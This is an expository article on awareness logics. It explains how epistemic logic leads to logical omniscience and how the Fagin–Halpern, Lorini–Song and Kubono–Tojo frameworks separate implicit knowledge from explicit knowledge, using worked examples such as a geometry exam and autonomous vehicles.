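# Awareness Logics for Agent Communication

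## Knowledge as possible worlds, and why it makes agents all-knowing

Awareness logics are formal systems for describing agents who can think and speak about only some of the propositions relevant to their situation. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced them in 1988 to fix a problem with epistemic logic, the standard logic of knowledge, in which every agent has thought of everything and worked out all the consequences of what it knows. Awareness logics distinguish between what an agent's information implies and what the agent can use. This distinction matters for communication because a speaker can only say what she can think of, and a listener may never have considered the subject of the message. Awareness logics keep most of the standard logic, so this section describes it first.

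*Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning* (Kubono, Racharak and Tojo, 2023) describes communication between rational agents as an exchange of messages, where each message is a logical formula and the receiver may revise its beliefs to fit. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example of what the receiver knows afterwards. Ann knows m, that she and Bob are meeting for dinner on the first Sunday of August. She emails this to Bob, and he reads it. Bob now knows m, and he also knows that Ann knows it. If K_a φ means "agent a knows φ", this is written K_b m ∧ K_b K_a m.

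Ann does not know whether Bob has read the email, so K_a K_b m and K_a ¬K_b m are both false. Bob can reply on Tuesday, and once Ann reads the reply, she knows that he knows that she knows m. But Bob cannot assume that she has read it, and every further email leaves its sender with the same doubt. A phone call removes this doubt by giving them common knowledge of m, which means that both know m, both know that both know m, and so on without end.

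### Worlds, accessibility and S5

The formal treatment goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation that the agent's information leaves open. A Kripke model makes this precise with three ingredients:

- a non-empty set W of possible worlds;
- for each agent a, an accessibility relation R_a, where w R_a v means that in world w, agent a considers v possible;
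- a valuation V, which fixes the atoms that are true at each world. An atom is a basic statement with no logical structure inside it, such as "it is raining".

Negation and "and" work as in ordinary logic. The knowledge formula K_a φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every v such that w R_a v.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate this with a job interview. Alice is due to interview Bob at noon in a coffeehouse. At ten to twelve each of them knows whether he or she will be on time, and neither knows this about the other. Two atoms, t_a ("Alice is on time") and t_b ("Bob is on time"), give four worlds. Each agent always considers the actual world possible, plus one more:

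| World | t_a | t_b | Alice also considers | Bob also considers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | true | v | s |
| v | true | false | w | u |
| s | false | true | u | w |
| u | false | false | s | v |

At w, Alice knows t_a, because it is true at both w and v. She does not know t_b, because it is false at v. The table also determines what they know about each other. Bob knows that Alice knows whether she is on time, since at w she knows that she is and at s she knows that she isn't. In every world, Alice knows that Bob does not know whether she is on time. This four-world model therefore includes a lot of knowledge about knowledge, whether or not the modeller wanted it.

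In this model the accessibility relations are equivalence relations: each world is accessible from itself (reflexive), accessibility runs both ways (symmetric), and it chains (transitive). That fits a reading on which two worlds are related when the agent cannot tell them apart. The logic of all such models is S5, and four principles sum it up:

| Principle | Formula | Reading | Property of the relation |
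|---|---|---|---|
| K | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | agents draw the conclusions of what they know | none needed |
| T | K_a φ → φ | agents know only truths | reflexive |
| 4 | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | agents know what they know | transitive |
| 5 | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | agents know what they don't know | Euclidean: any two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other |

Principle 4 is redundant because it follows from the others. Philosophers attack principle 5, negative introspection, the most, and Hintikka himself rejected it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), he did so because accessibility is not symmetric. A state in which the agent has learned more is an alternative to her present state, but her present state is not an alternative to that better-informed one. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues object with a more everyday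 example. Many of their readers do not know what Moore's paradox is and, before opening the book, presumably did not know that they did not know it.

### Logical omniscience

The objections to 4 and 5 are well known, but the deeper trouble comes from K. It needs one partner, the rule of necessitation: if a formula is valid, meaning true at every world of every model, then every agent knows it. Suppose that ψ follows logically from φ. Then:

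1. φ → ψ is valid.
2. By necessitation, K_a(φ → ψ).
3. By axiom K, K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ).
4. From 2 and 3, K_a φ → K_a ψ.

So an agent who knows φ knows everything that follows from φ, however long the proof. Necessitation alone implies that the agent knows every logical truth. Logicians call the combination logical omniscience.

Weakening S5 does not avoid logical omniscience, which follows from defining knowledge as truth in all accessible worlds. Dropping T, 4 or 5 only loosens the conditions on the accessibility relation, and K holds for any such relation. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* locates the problem in the possible-worlds semantics itself, and its discussion covers weaker systems such as K45, which lacks T and suits belief better than knowledge.

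Logical omniscience is plainly wrong as a description of an agent with limited time and memory. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that an agent who knows today's date, today's weekday and the rules for leap years must, by K, know what day of the week July 26, 5018 will be. Most people could work this out, but very few know it. In general, working out what follows from one's knowledge may not even be feasible. Deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is valid is co-NP-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no efficient method handles every case. Cryptography depends on this kind of limit, since an omniscient eavesdropper would already know the prime factors of any number she was shown.

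Agents who lack a concept pose a different problem, which more computing power would not solve. In standard epistemic logic, q ∨ ¬q is valid for any atom q, so every agent knows it. Likewise, p → (p ∨ q) is valid, so an agent who knows p also knows p ∨ q. If Alice knows that she will be on time, then she also knows that she will be on time or neutrinos have mass, even if she has never heard of neutrinos. The inference takes one trivial step, but Alice lacks q, the proposition that neutrinos have mass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this problem to the assumption in standard epistemic logic that one fixed set of atoms covers all the propositions there are for the agent.

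Hintikka saw the first problem in 1962, when he wrote that someone who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", especially when the two are complicated. His first answer was to change the vocabulary. He called q "defensible" given what the agent knows, and denying q "indefensible", whether or not the agent can see this. Critics replied that this treats the problem as a fault in the proposition, when it comes from the agent's limited abilities. Later he and others added "impossible" worlds, where the laws of logic fail and which an agent may mistake for real possibilities. Awareness logic instead leaves the worlds unchanged and restricts which of the resulting knowledge the agent can use.

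The idealisation is still useful for some systems. Suppose a processor can read the variables x and y. Two states are indistinguishable to it exactly when they agree on x and y. Indistinguishability is then an equivalence relation, so all of S5 applies. The designer says the processor "knows" a fact when its readings guarantee that fact. Nobody expects the processor to report what it knows, but the idealisation becomes a problem for agents that have to.

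### What a message does to a model

The simplest message is a public announcement, a true statement that everyone hears and believes, and that everyone knows everyone heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) defines announcing φ as deleting every world where φ is false and leaving the remaining arrows and the valuation unchanged. The formula [φ!]ψ means that ψ is true after a truthful announcement of φ.

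In the interview example, suppose the actual world is v, where Alice is on time and Bob is late. Somebody announces to both of them that at least one will be on time, which rules out world u, where both are late. Bob had considered v and u possible, so only v remains and he now knows that Alice will be on time. Alice had considered w and v possible, and both remain, so she learns nothing about whether Bob is late. What each of them learns from the announcement depends on which worlds they considered possible beforehand.

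An announcement can make itself false. Suppose someone announces "Bob is late and Alice does not know it" at v, where it is true. The announcement deletes w and s, so Alice now knows that Bob is late, and the second half no longer holds. Logicians call such sentences Moore sentences. Atoms stay true when announced, so announcing an atom p makes p common knowledge.

Most messages are not public. For these, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced event models in 1998. An event model looks like a Kripke model with events in place of worlds. It consists of a set E of possible events, a relation for each agent that records which events the agent thinks may be occurring, and a precondition pre(e) for each event e, a formula that must be true for e to happen. The product update combines a Kripke model with an event model:

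- the new worlds are the pairs (x, e) where pre(e) is true at x;
- agent a has an arrow from (x, e) to (y, f) exactly when she has one from x to y and one from e to f;
- the atoms true at (x, e) are those that were true at x.

Suppose Carol privately tells Alice that Bob is late, and Bob doesn't suspect that anyone is saying anything. Two events are enough to model this. Event e is the message, with precondition ¬t_b. In event f, nothing happens, and its precondition is always true. When e occurs, Alice considers only e possible and Bob considers only f possible. When f occurs, both consider only f possible.

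The update gives six worlds: (v, e) and (u, e), where Bob is late and the message went out, and each of the four old worlds paired with f. The actual world is (v, e). Alice used to consider w possible as well, but Bob is on time at w, so there is no world (w, e), and she now knows that Bob is late. Bob's arrows from (v, e) lead to (v, f) and (u, f), where Alice is still unsure about him, so he is certain, wrongly, that she does not know he is late. Principle T fails for Bob because he no longer considers the actual world possible, and K_b now describes belief rather than knowledge.

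This machinery can represent secrets, suspicion and deception. But the update only copies, deletes and reconnects worlds. It leaves the set of atomic propositions unchanged, so no message can introduce an agent to a proposition that she was not already aware of in the model.

### Three ways of not knowing

Alice may be uncertain whether Bob is late, because he is late in some of the worlds she considers possible and not in others. She then doesn't know that he is late, but she can still think about the question and ask it.

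She may also fail to know it because a message went astray. In van Ditmarsch and colleagues' version, Bob leaves a message on Carol's answering machine asking her to warn Alice, and Carol does not get it in time. Alice is then just as uncertain as if Bob had never called. The difference shows up in Bob, who considers it possible that Alice knows. The model needs two worlds with identical facts, one in which Alice knows that Bob is late and one in which she doesn't, and Bob cannot tell them apart. (A message can also arrive and pass the listener by, which is the business of the logics of attention.)

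S5 models cannot describe an agent who is unaware of a proposition. Kubono and colleagues imagine two owners of convenience stores. The first has heard of a new supply route that halves the price of products, and the second has no idea that such a route exists. Let n be the proposition that the route exists. If n is true in all the worlds accessible to the second owner, he knows n in the model. If it is false in all of them, he knows ¬n. If the worlds disagree, he does not know n, and by principle 5 he knows that he does not know it, even though he has never thought of n. Awareness logics therefore tend to give up principle 5 for explicit knowledge, the kind an agent can use and state. In the logic of *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), for instance, explicit knowledge obeys T and 4 but not 5.

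"Aware" has two senses in this literature. Kubono and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Davide Grossi and Fernando Velázquez-Quesada, distinguish awareness *of* a proposition, which is being able to refer to it at all, from awareness *that* it is true, which is having acknowledged its truth through reasoning or observation. Only the first sense fits the store owner, who lacks awareness of n. By contrast, a pupil who understands a question but can answer it only after asking a few more questions of his own has awareness of the answer from the start, but at first lacks awareness that it is true.

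The two complaints against omniscience roughly match the distinction between *awareness that* and *awareness of*. The agent who has not worked out the weekday of a date in 5018 lacks *awareness that*, and Alice, in the neutrino example, lacks *awareness of*. Some logics require both for explicit knowledge. Kubono and colleagues use only *awareness of*, as does the simplest form of Fagin and Halpern's proposal, which gives each agent a set of atoms that it can think about. The operator K_a keeps its truth clause but now stands for implicit knowledge, written I_a φ, which means that φ follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent could ever express φ.

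## Awareness sets: the Fagin–Halpern definition of explicit knowledge

Fagin and Halpern took the distinction between implicit and explicit belief from Hector Levesque. In Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), each agent has a fairly small set of explicit beliefs and an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes all the consequences of the explicit ones. Levesque evaluated explicit beliefs in "situations" instead of possible worlds. A situation may be partial, with some atoms neither true nor false, or incoherent, with some atoms both.

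Both departures weaken omniscience. If p is neither true nor false in some situation the agent considers possible, then p ∨ ¬p is not true there, so she need not believe it. If p is both true and false in a situation, then p and p → q are both true there, since ¬p is enough to make the implication true. But q may still fail, so she can believe p and p → q without believing q.

Unfortunately, she can then also believe p ∧ ¬p. Michael Wooldridge's survey note *Levesque – belief and awareness* (1994) lists other complaints. Levesque's logic did not seem to allow beliefs about beliefs, and his situations were "if anything, more mysterious" than possible worlds.

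Fagin and Halpern responded with three logics in their conference paper *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985). The full paper, published under the same title in 1988, also adds time, so that agents can acquire knowledge and forget it.

One of the three logics stays close to Levesque's, keeping the partial situations but dropping the incoherent ones. It also allows several agents and beliefs about beliefs. Awareness applies only to atoms. The agents cannot believe a contradiction, but they believe q whenever they believe p and p → q.

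Another logic, that of local reasoning, treats an agent as a "society of minds". She has several frames of mind, each a non-empty set of states, and she believes φ if φ is true throughout at least one of them. She can therefore believe p in one frame and ¬p in another, but she cannot believe p ∧ ¬p, because no state makes it true. She implicitly believes whatever is true in every state common to all her frames, so if they have no state in common, she implicitly believes everything, including falsehood.

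The remaining proposal, the logic of general awareness, is the one that most later work builds on.

### The awareness structure

An awareness structure is a Kripke model with one extra ingredient. For each agent i, a function 𝒜_i assigns to every world w a set of formulas 𝒜_i(w), the agent's awareness set at that world. Atoms, negation and "and" work as before, and so does implicit knowledge: I_i φ still requires φ to be true at every world that i considers possible. The two new truth clauses are:

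- A_i φ is true at w if and only if φ belongs to 𝒜_i(w);
- E_i φ is true at w if and only if I_i φ and A_i φ are both true at w.

A_i φ is true at a world exactly when φ is in agent i's awareness set at that world, regardless of what φ means. The set may differ from world to world, and it may contain formulas about knowledge and awareness, including other agents' awareness.

The last clause defines explicit knowledge as the conjunction of implicit knowledge and awareness. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* calls this idea a "mainstay" of the field, but argues that awareness of a conclusion may not be enough for knowing it.

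In an example from the same paper, someone reading a cookbook knows the colour of her smartphone but is not thinking about it. Let q be "her phone is black", and add an atom p, "the oven should be at 180 degrees", which she has just read. The model has two worlds, w, where both atoms are true, and v, where only p is true. She can tell them apart, so at each world she considers only that world possible. At both worlds, her awareness set consists of p and every formula built from p alone.

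| Formula | Reading | At w | At v |
|---|---|---|---|
| I p | her information implies p | true | true |
| I q | her information implies q | true | false |
| A p | she is aware of p | true | true |
| A q | she is aware of q | false | false |
| E p | she explicitly knows p | true | true |
| E q | she explicitly knows q | false | false |
| E (p ∨ q) | she explicitly knows that p or q | false | false |
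| E (q ∨ ¬q) | she explicitly knows that q or not q | false | false |
| I ¬E q | her information implies that she doesn't explicitly know q | true | true |
| E ¬E q | she explicitly knows that she doesn't explicitly know q | false | false |

At w, her information implies that the phone is black, and at v it implies that it isn't. But her explicit knowledge is the same at both, so if she reported all of it, a listener could not tell which of the two worlds they were in.

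The last two rows show why principle 5 fails for explicit knowledge. She doesn't explicitly know q, and her information implies that she doesn't. But the formula ¬E q contains q, so it is not on her list either.

This logic lasted partly because it is easy to add to an existing one. Wooldridge's note credits it with "a very much simpler semantics" than Levesque's. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* restates the completeness theorem, which says that adding the single axiom E_i φ ↔ (I_i φ ∧ A_i φ) to whatever axioms suit implicit knowledge gives a system that proves exactly the valid formulas. Awareness needs no axioms of its own because an awareness set can be any set of formulas. That freedom also lets researchers use the same framework for quite different ideas of awareness.

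### Which kinds of omniscience survive

Agents are still logically omniscient in their implicit knowledge, since its truth clause has not changed. The properties of explicit knowledge depend on which formulas the modeller allows in the awareness sets.

If the awareness sets can be arbitrary, explicit knowledge has almost no closure properties. If the cook's list contains p and p → q but not q, then at w she explicitly knows the first two but not q. She can also explicitly know p ∧ q without explicitly knowing q ∧ p, because these are different strings and the list may contain only one of them.

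*Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Riccardo Pucella, makes this precise for a single agent. If her accessibility relation is an equivalence relation, as in S5, then the only law that explicit knowledge obeys beyond those of propositional logic is that what she knows is true. If the modeller lets her consider no world possible, that law no longer holds. Every formula is then trivially true in all the worlds she considers possible, so she implicitly knows every formula, and her awareness set alone determines what she knows explicitly. Halpern and Pucella conclude that for any set of formulas, some awareness structure contains an agent who explicitly knows exactly those formulas.

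Explicit knowledge keeps much more of its logical closure when the awareness set consists of atoms and the agent is aware of every formula she can build from them. She then explicitly knows every logical truth built from those atoms. If she explicitly knows p and p → q, she also explicitly knows q, because she could not be aware of p → q without being aware of q. Lorini and Song state the general rule in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*. An agent explicitly believes ψ if ψ follows logically from premises φ₁, …, φₖ that she explicitly believes, and she is aware of any atoms in ψ that do not occur in those premises.

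So the only inferences an agent can miss are those whose conclusion contains an atom she is not aware of, such as the step from p to p ∨ q. This handles the example of Alice and the neutrinos, but not the calendar example. An agent who is aware of the atom "July 26, 5018 is a Sunday" still explicitly knows that it is a Sunday, without having to work it out. Similarly, the eavesdropper still explicitly knows the prime factors, as long as she is aware of the statements that name them.

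### Conditions on awareness sets

The 1988 paper puts no restrictions on awareness sets, but it discusses several that a modeller might want.

A mild condition is closure under subformulas, which means that if φ is in the set, so is every part of φ. This restores the inference from p and p → q to q, since q is part of p → q. An agent may still explicitly know both p and q without explicitly knowing p ∧ q, because the longer formula may be missing from her set. Closure under subformulas suits a program that evaluates a formula by first evaluating its parts, but not one that recognises "φ or not φ" as true by its shape without examining φ.

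A stronger condition is that atoms generate awareness. The agent is aware of φ if and only if she is aware of every atom in At(φ). Several other properties follow at once, because they concern formulas with the same atoms:

- she is aware of φ exactly when she is aware of ¬φ;
- she is aware of φ exactly when she is aware of "I know φ";
- she is aware of φ exactly when she is aware of "I am aware of φ".

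In *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) finds the first of these natural if awareness means being able to think about something. Someone who can think about whether the mould *Penicillium rubens* has antibiotic properties can also think about its not having them. Knowledge is not symmetric in this way, since someone who knows that the mould has these properties does not also know that it lacks them.

Schipper is less sure about the condition as a whole. An agent may be able to think about each of twenty atoms but not about one enormous formula that contains them all. Sometimes people lack the connection between thoughts they already have. Atom-generated awareness cannot represent this, nor can it represent effects of order. Schipper's example is a list of search results. People usually stop reading at the first satisfactory result and stay unaware of better ones further down. If a long conjunction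 stands for the list, an agent might be aware of φ ∧ ψ but not of ψ ∧ φ. General awareness can represent this, although Schipper knew of nobody who had tried it.

The third condition is that agents know what they are aware of. Formally, if w R_i v, then 𝒜_i(w) = 𝒜_i(v). An agent therefore implicitly knows whether she is aware of φ. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) has separate axioms for knowledge of awareness and knowledge of unawareness. Under atom-generated awareness, only knowledge of awareness can be explicit. An agent cannot explicitly know that she is unaware of q in particular, because the formula ¬A_i q contains q.

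The third condition matters for principle 4. Suppose that i explicitly knows φ in an S5 model where atoms generate awareness. Then:

1. I_i φ holds, so by principle 4 for implicit knowledge, I_i I_i φ holds.
2. A_i φ holds, so by the third condition, I_i A_i φ holds.
3. Together these give I_i E_i φ.
4. E_i φ has the same atoms as φ, so i is aware of it, and therefore E_i E_i φ.

Without the third condition, step 2 fails, and the agent may know φ explicitly while considering it possible that she is unaware of φ.

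This condition fits an agent who can inspect her own vocabulary. It restricts only what she thinks about her own awareness, so a second agent can still be uncertain about what she is aware of. A model can represent this uncertainty with two worlds that the second agent cannot tell apart and in which the first agent has different awareness sets.

In *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo call awareness "propositionally determined" if agents are aware of a formula exactly when they are aware of every atom in it, and if they also know what they are aware of. Several models that economists built independently are special cases of propositionally determined awareness.

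### Vocabulary or computing time

These conditions reflect two ideas of awareness. On the first, an agent is aware of φ if she is familiar with the atoms in φ. On the second, which Fagin and Halpern also propose, an agent is aware of φ if "he can compute whether or not it is true" within some limit on time or memory. Lorini and Song call the first idea relevance-based and the second accessibility-based.

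The computing reading, unlike the vocabulary reading, can explain why an agent with ten seconds to spare doesn't explicitly know the weekday of July 26, 5018. She cannot work it out in that time, so the formula is not in her awareness set. But this reading fits badly with two of the conditions above. Atoms do not generate awareness, since a long formula may take far longer to evaluate than any of its atoms. And an agent need not know what she is aware of, since she would have to know which calculations will finish in time before running them.

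The computing reading also gives little detail about how an agent computes. Halpern and Pucella think it works best when the modeller doesn't care about the algorithm. Suppose Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, but has no idea what method Eve uses. Alice can assign one probability to the worlds in which Eve is aware of the message's content and another to the worlds in which she isn't. But if Alice knows that Eve has one of a few algorithms, a model that includes those algorithms will do better.

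Halpern and Pucella's other example shows a weakness of awareness structures. Alice doesn't know whether a number n is prime, and in fact it is. An awareness structure can represent her with a single world, where n is prime and "n is prime" is missing from her awareness set. It follows correctly that she doesn't explicitly know that n is prime, but for the wrong reason. Intuitively, she is in doubt between two possibilities, and the model contains only one. They prefer to add an impossible world where n is composite.

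Halpern and Pucella think awareness structures fit best where the agent lacks a concept, which is where the vocabulary reading is natural. Building the model is then no harder than building an ordinary Kripke model, because the modeller only has to decide which atoms each agent has. They also warn that an awareness structure describes the situation as the modeller sees it. If an agent is unaware of p, p would not appear in a model drawn from her own point of view. The cook, for example, has no worlds in mind that differ in the colour of her phone.

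### The objection that awareness sets explain nothing

The modeller specifies the awareness set as part of the model. The only explanation for why the cook doesn't explicitly know that her phone is black (q) is therefore that the modeller left q out of her set. Halpern and Pucella write that anyone who uses an awareness structure "must explain where the awareness function is coming from".

Their result about arbitrary sets makes the demand harder to dismiss. If every possible pattern of explicit knowledge fits some structure, then finding one for a particular agent is no achievement. But they say that the rival approaches need similar explanations. Someone who uses impossible worlds has to say which ones, and someone who models knowledge with an algorithm has to say which algorithm.

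The atom version is less open to criticism because it commits the modeller to a rule that an agent could turn out to violate, namely the closure rule stated by Lorini and Song. It still doesn't explain why the agent is aware of these atoms and not others.

Konolige was an early critic of the approach, in his 1986 paper *What Awareness Isn't*. He had already proposed an alternative in *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics* (1984), which gave an agent an initial set of beliefs in some internal language and a process for deriving some of their consequences, though not necessarily all. The agent's beliefs then depend on what it stores and how it reasons, both of which a programmer can inspect.

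### Awareness from a belief base

Lorini and Song (2022) apply a similar idea to awareness. They call their system the Logic of Doxastic Attitudes with Awareness, "doxastic" meaning "about belief". Each agent i has a belief base B_i, a set of formulas that serves as a rough stand-in for its working memory. The agents also share a context, the body of common information they use to draw inferences. The model then defines everything else from these:

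- i explicitly believes α if and only if α is in B_i;
- i is aware of an atom if and only if the atom occurs in some formula in B_i, so i's awareness set is At(B_i);
- i considers a state possible if every formula in B_i is true in it;
- i implicitly believes φ if φ is true in every state in the context that i considers possible.

The modeller therefore does not choose awareness sets or accessibility relations separately. Since a base may contain falsehoods, this is a logic of belief. If each agent's base is also required to be true at every state in the context, implicit belief obeys principle T.

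Lorini and Song illustrate the shared context with an example of two autonomous vehicles, in which the context contains two driving rules: a vehicle ought to stop if the light is red, and it may continue if the light is green. Vehicle 1 is at the traffic light, and its belief base contains only *red*. Vehicle 2 is too far away to see the light, and its belief base is empty.

By the definitions, vehicle 1 implicitly believes that it ought to stop, because it ought to stop in every red-light state in the context. But its only stored formula is *red*, so it is not aware of the atom *oughtStop*. Vehicle 2 implicitly believes the rules and isn't aware of anything. This is slightly odd for vehicles that are supposed to share the rules, but awareness here covers only what is in the private base.

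If the rule *red → oughtStop* is also stored in vehicle 1's base, the vehicle becomes aware of *oughtStop* and still implicitly believes that it ought to stop. It does not explicitly believe this, because *oughtStop* on its own is not in the base. Lorini and Song use a case of this form, with a base containing p₁ and p₁ → p₂, to show that implicit belief plus awareness does not amount to explicit belief in their logic. The agent has the premises and the vocabulary but hasn't drawn the conclusion yet. Only one direction of Fagin and Halpern's definition holds in this logic, namely that explicit belief implies both implicit belief and awareness.

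The three logics that Lorini and Song compare differ as follows:

| | Atom-generated awareness | General awareness | Belief bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modeller supplies | accessibility and sets of atoms | accessibility and sets of formulas | belief bases and a shared context |
| Aware of φ means | having the atoms in φ | φ is on the list, for instance because the agent can quickly check it | having the atoms in φ |
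| Explicit belief is | implicit belief plus awareness | implicit belief plus awareness | whatever is in the base |
| Agents believe what follows from their explicit beliefs | yes, within their vocabulary | not in general | not in general |

This answers the objection fairly well for a software agent. Its designers can read what it is aware of from its database, and the model predicts how awareness changes, since adding a formula α to the base adds the atoms of α to the awareness set. The answer is weaker for people, because nobody can list what is in a person's working memory, so the modeller has to stipulate the base.

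Any set of atoms, finite or infinite, can be an agent's awareness set if its base contains the right formulas. The modeller can make an agent aware of p without giving it an opinion about p by storing p ∨ ¬p in the base. Lorini and Song use this method to translate atom-generated awareness into their own logic, giving each agent one such tautology for every atom in its awareness set.

Without such padding, an agent cannot think about a proposition that it has no belief about. Lorini and Song accept this and treat mere thinking and imagining as secondary to belief. This is awkward for modelling conversation, because someone who hears an unfamiliar question thinks about its subject before she has any view on the answer. The logic would have to add a tautology to her beliefs when she hears the question.

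### Complexity

Lorini and Song also prove that the satisfiability problem for their logic is PSPACE-complete. This is the problem of deciding whether a given formula is true at some state of some model. A designer might solve it to check whether a specification such as "vehicle 1 implicitly believes that it ought to stop and is unaware of stopping" is consistent. PSPACE-completeness means that a computer can solve the problem using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. The time needed may still grow exponentially.

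They prove the upper bound by translating their logic into the logic of general awareness. The translation introduces a new atom for each agent i and atom p, meaning "p is in i's vocabulary". Agent i's explicit belief in α becomes explicit belief in the Fagin–Halpern sense, conjoined with i's new atom for each atom in At(α). The translated formula is only polynomially longer than the original, and Thomas Ågotnes and Natasha Alechina had shown in 2007 that satisfiability for general awareness is in PSPACE. The lower bound comes from ordinary modal logic with several agents, which is PSPACE-hard even without awareness. Deriving awareness from stored beliefs therefore doesn't raise the complexity class.

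The complexity stays the same when the language can also describe an agent privately adding a formula to its base. For the language with public announcements, Lorini and Song prove that the problem is decidable, meaning some procedure always settles it, but they do not give its exact complexity.

In the basic version of the logic, agents do not automatically know what they are aware of. A state counts as possible for an agent if it makes the agent's stored beliefs true, even if the agent has a different belief base in that state. Lorini and Song suggest also requiring the base to be the same, which would give agents full introspection about their beliefs and awareness, but they leave the axioms for this variant to future work. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) returns to taking awareness sets as given rather than using belief bases, and changes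 the definition of explicit knowledge.

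## Why being aware of a conclusion may not be enough to know it

Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, an agent explicitly knows anything she implicitly knows and is aware of, regardless of how she would have to reach it. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, Yudai Kubono and Satoshi Tojo argue that this attributes too much knowledge to agents. An agent may be aware of a conclusion but unaware of a premise she needs to reach it, and in that case, they say, she doesn't explicitly know the conclusion. Their alternative, Awareness-Based Indistinguishability Logic (AIL), still uses atom-generated awareness.

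### A student who lacks a premise

Their example is a geometry exam. Two students, a and b, look at a diagram and answer the question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" The last step of the proof uses three premises:

- p₂: the sides DA and DC are equal;
- p₃: the angles DAC and DCA add up to 60 degrees;
- f₃: angles opposite equal sides are equal.

Angle x is one of the two equal angles, so it is half of 60 degrees. Call this conclusion p₄. The proof derives p₃ from an earlier rule, that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. Student a is aware of everything in the proof, including this rule. Student b is unaware of the rule and never reaches p₃, so Kubono and Tojo leave p₃ out of her awareness set. She is aware of p₂, f₃ and p₄, since p₄ is what the question asks about.

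Both students have learned the rules and can see the diagram, so Kubono and Tojo assume that all three premises, and the implication from them to p₄, belong to their implicit knowledge. Write φ for p₂ ∧ p₃ ∧ f₃. Then for student b:

1. I_b φ and I_b(φ → p₄), by assumption.
2. I_b p₄, by axiom K for implicit knowledge.
3. A_b p₄, because she has read the question.
4. E_b p₄, by Fagin and Halpern's definition.

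So the older logic says that b knows the answer, although she cannot get to it. The same steps work for any formulas, which makes the following valid in that logic:

I φ ∧ I(φ → ψ) → (A ψ → E ψ)

The formula requires awareness of the conclusion ψ but not of the premise φ. Nobody can reject it and keep the old definition, because putting ψ in place of φ gives I ψ → (A ψ → E ψ), which is half of the definition itself. (Everyone implicitly knows ψ → ψ.)

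Kubono and Tojo suggest that "one may take" the view that someone who claims to know a conclusion by inference must have inferred it only from propositions she is aware of. They also apply this view to a software system whose implicit knowledge is everything that follows from its knowledge base and whose awareness covers whatever is in focus. On their view, the system explicitly knows what it can infer from the propositions in focus. The older definition also counts as explicit knowledge conclusions that are in focus but depend on material outside the focus.

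### Worlds that an unaware agent cannot tell apart

Write w ~_i v for ordinary accessibility, meaning that agent i's information does not separate w from v. AIL assumes that this is an equivalence relation and that agents know what they are aware of. It then adds a relation called awareness-indistinguishability, written w ≈_i v, which holds when

- i has the same awareness set at w and v, and
- w and v agree on every atom in that set.

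The two worlds may differ in any atom that i is unaware of. This relation can hold even when her information separates the worlds, because they may differ only in atoms she can't think about.

Kubono and Tojo compose the two relations. A single step from w goes to some world that is awareness-indistinguishable from w, and then to some world that is accessible from there. Either half of the step may stay where it is. The transitive closure, written (~_i ∘ ≈_i)⁺, relates w to every world that i can reach in one or more steps. The formula [∘⁺]_i φ means that φ is true at all of those worlds, and the new definition is:

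E_i φ is true at w if and only if A_i φ and [∘⁺]_i φ are both true at w.

The operator [∘⁺]_i has the same structure as common knowledge. If one person cannot distinguish worlds related by ~_i and another cannot distinguish those related by ≈_i, then [∘⁺]_i φ means that φ is common knowledge between them.

*Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (Kubono, 2024) had already used this closure in a logic where an agent's awareness set is the same at every world. AIL lets the set vary between worlds.

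The geometry model has three worlds, with w as the actual one:

| World | p₂ | p₃ | f₃ | p₄ | Other worlds accessible to both students | Other worlds b cannot distinguish for lack of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | true | true | true | none | v |
| v | true | false | true | true | u | w |
| u | true | false | true | false | v | none |

(One sentence of the paper names p₂ as the atom that b lacks, but the sets it lists leave out p₃.)

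At v, where p₃ is false, the last step of the proof is unavailable, so neither student could tell whether x is 30 degrees, and v and u are therefore accessible from each other. At w, both students implicitly know p₄, because only w is accessible from w. Student a is aware of all four atoms, so from w she reaches only w, and she explicitly knows p₄. Student b reaches v from w because she is unaware of p₃, and then u from v because her information would not distinguish v from u. Since p₄ is false at u, she doesn't explicitly know p₄. She still explicitly knows p₂ and f₃, which are true at all three worlds.

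One step is enough to reach u here, but the closure matters for introspection. A single composed step is not in general an equivalence relation, but the closure is, so explicit knowledge satisfies principles T and 4.

### What Kubono and Tojo prove

Every accessible world is also reachable, so explicit knowledge still implies implicit knowledge, and it implies awareness by definition. The converse fails, as student b shows. Principle 5 fails too, but a weaker version holds:

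¬E_i φ ∧ A_i φ → E_i ¬E_i φ

If an agent is aware of φ but doesn't explicitly know it, she explicitly knows that she doesn't. Student b can therefore truthfully answer "I don't know" to the exam question. Under the older definition, she would answer "yes".

The paper also lists the corresponding principle about implicit knowledge, ¬I_i φ ∧ A_i φ → E_i ¬I_i φ, as valid, but its own geometry model is a counterexample. At v, student b is aware of p₄ but does not implicitly know it. From v she can reach w, where she does implicitly know p₄, so at v she can't explicitly know that she doesn't implicitly know it. The definition lets agents report what they don't explicitly know, but gives less information about what they could report of their implicit knowledge.

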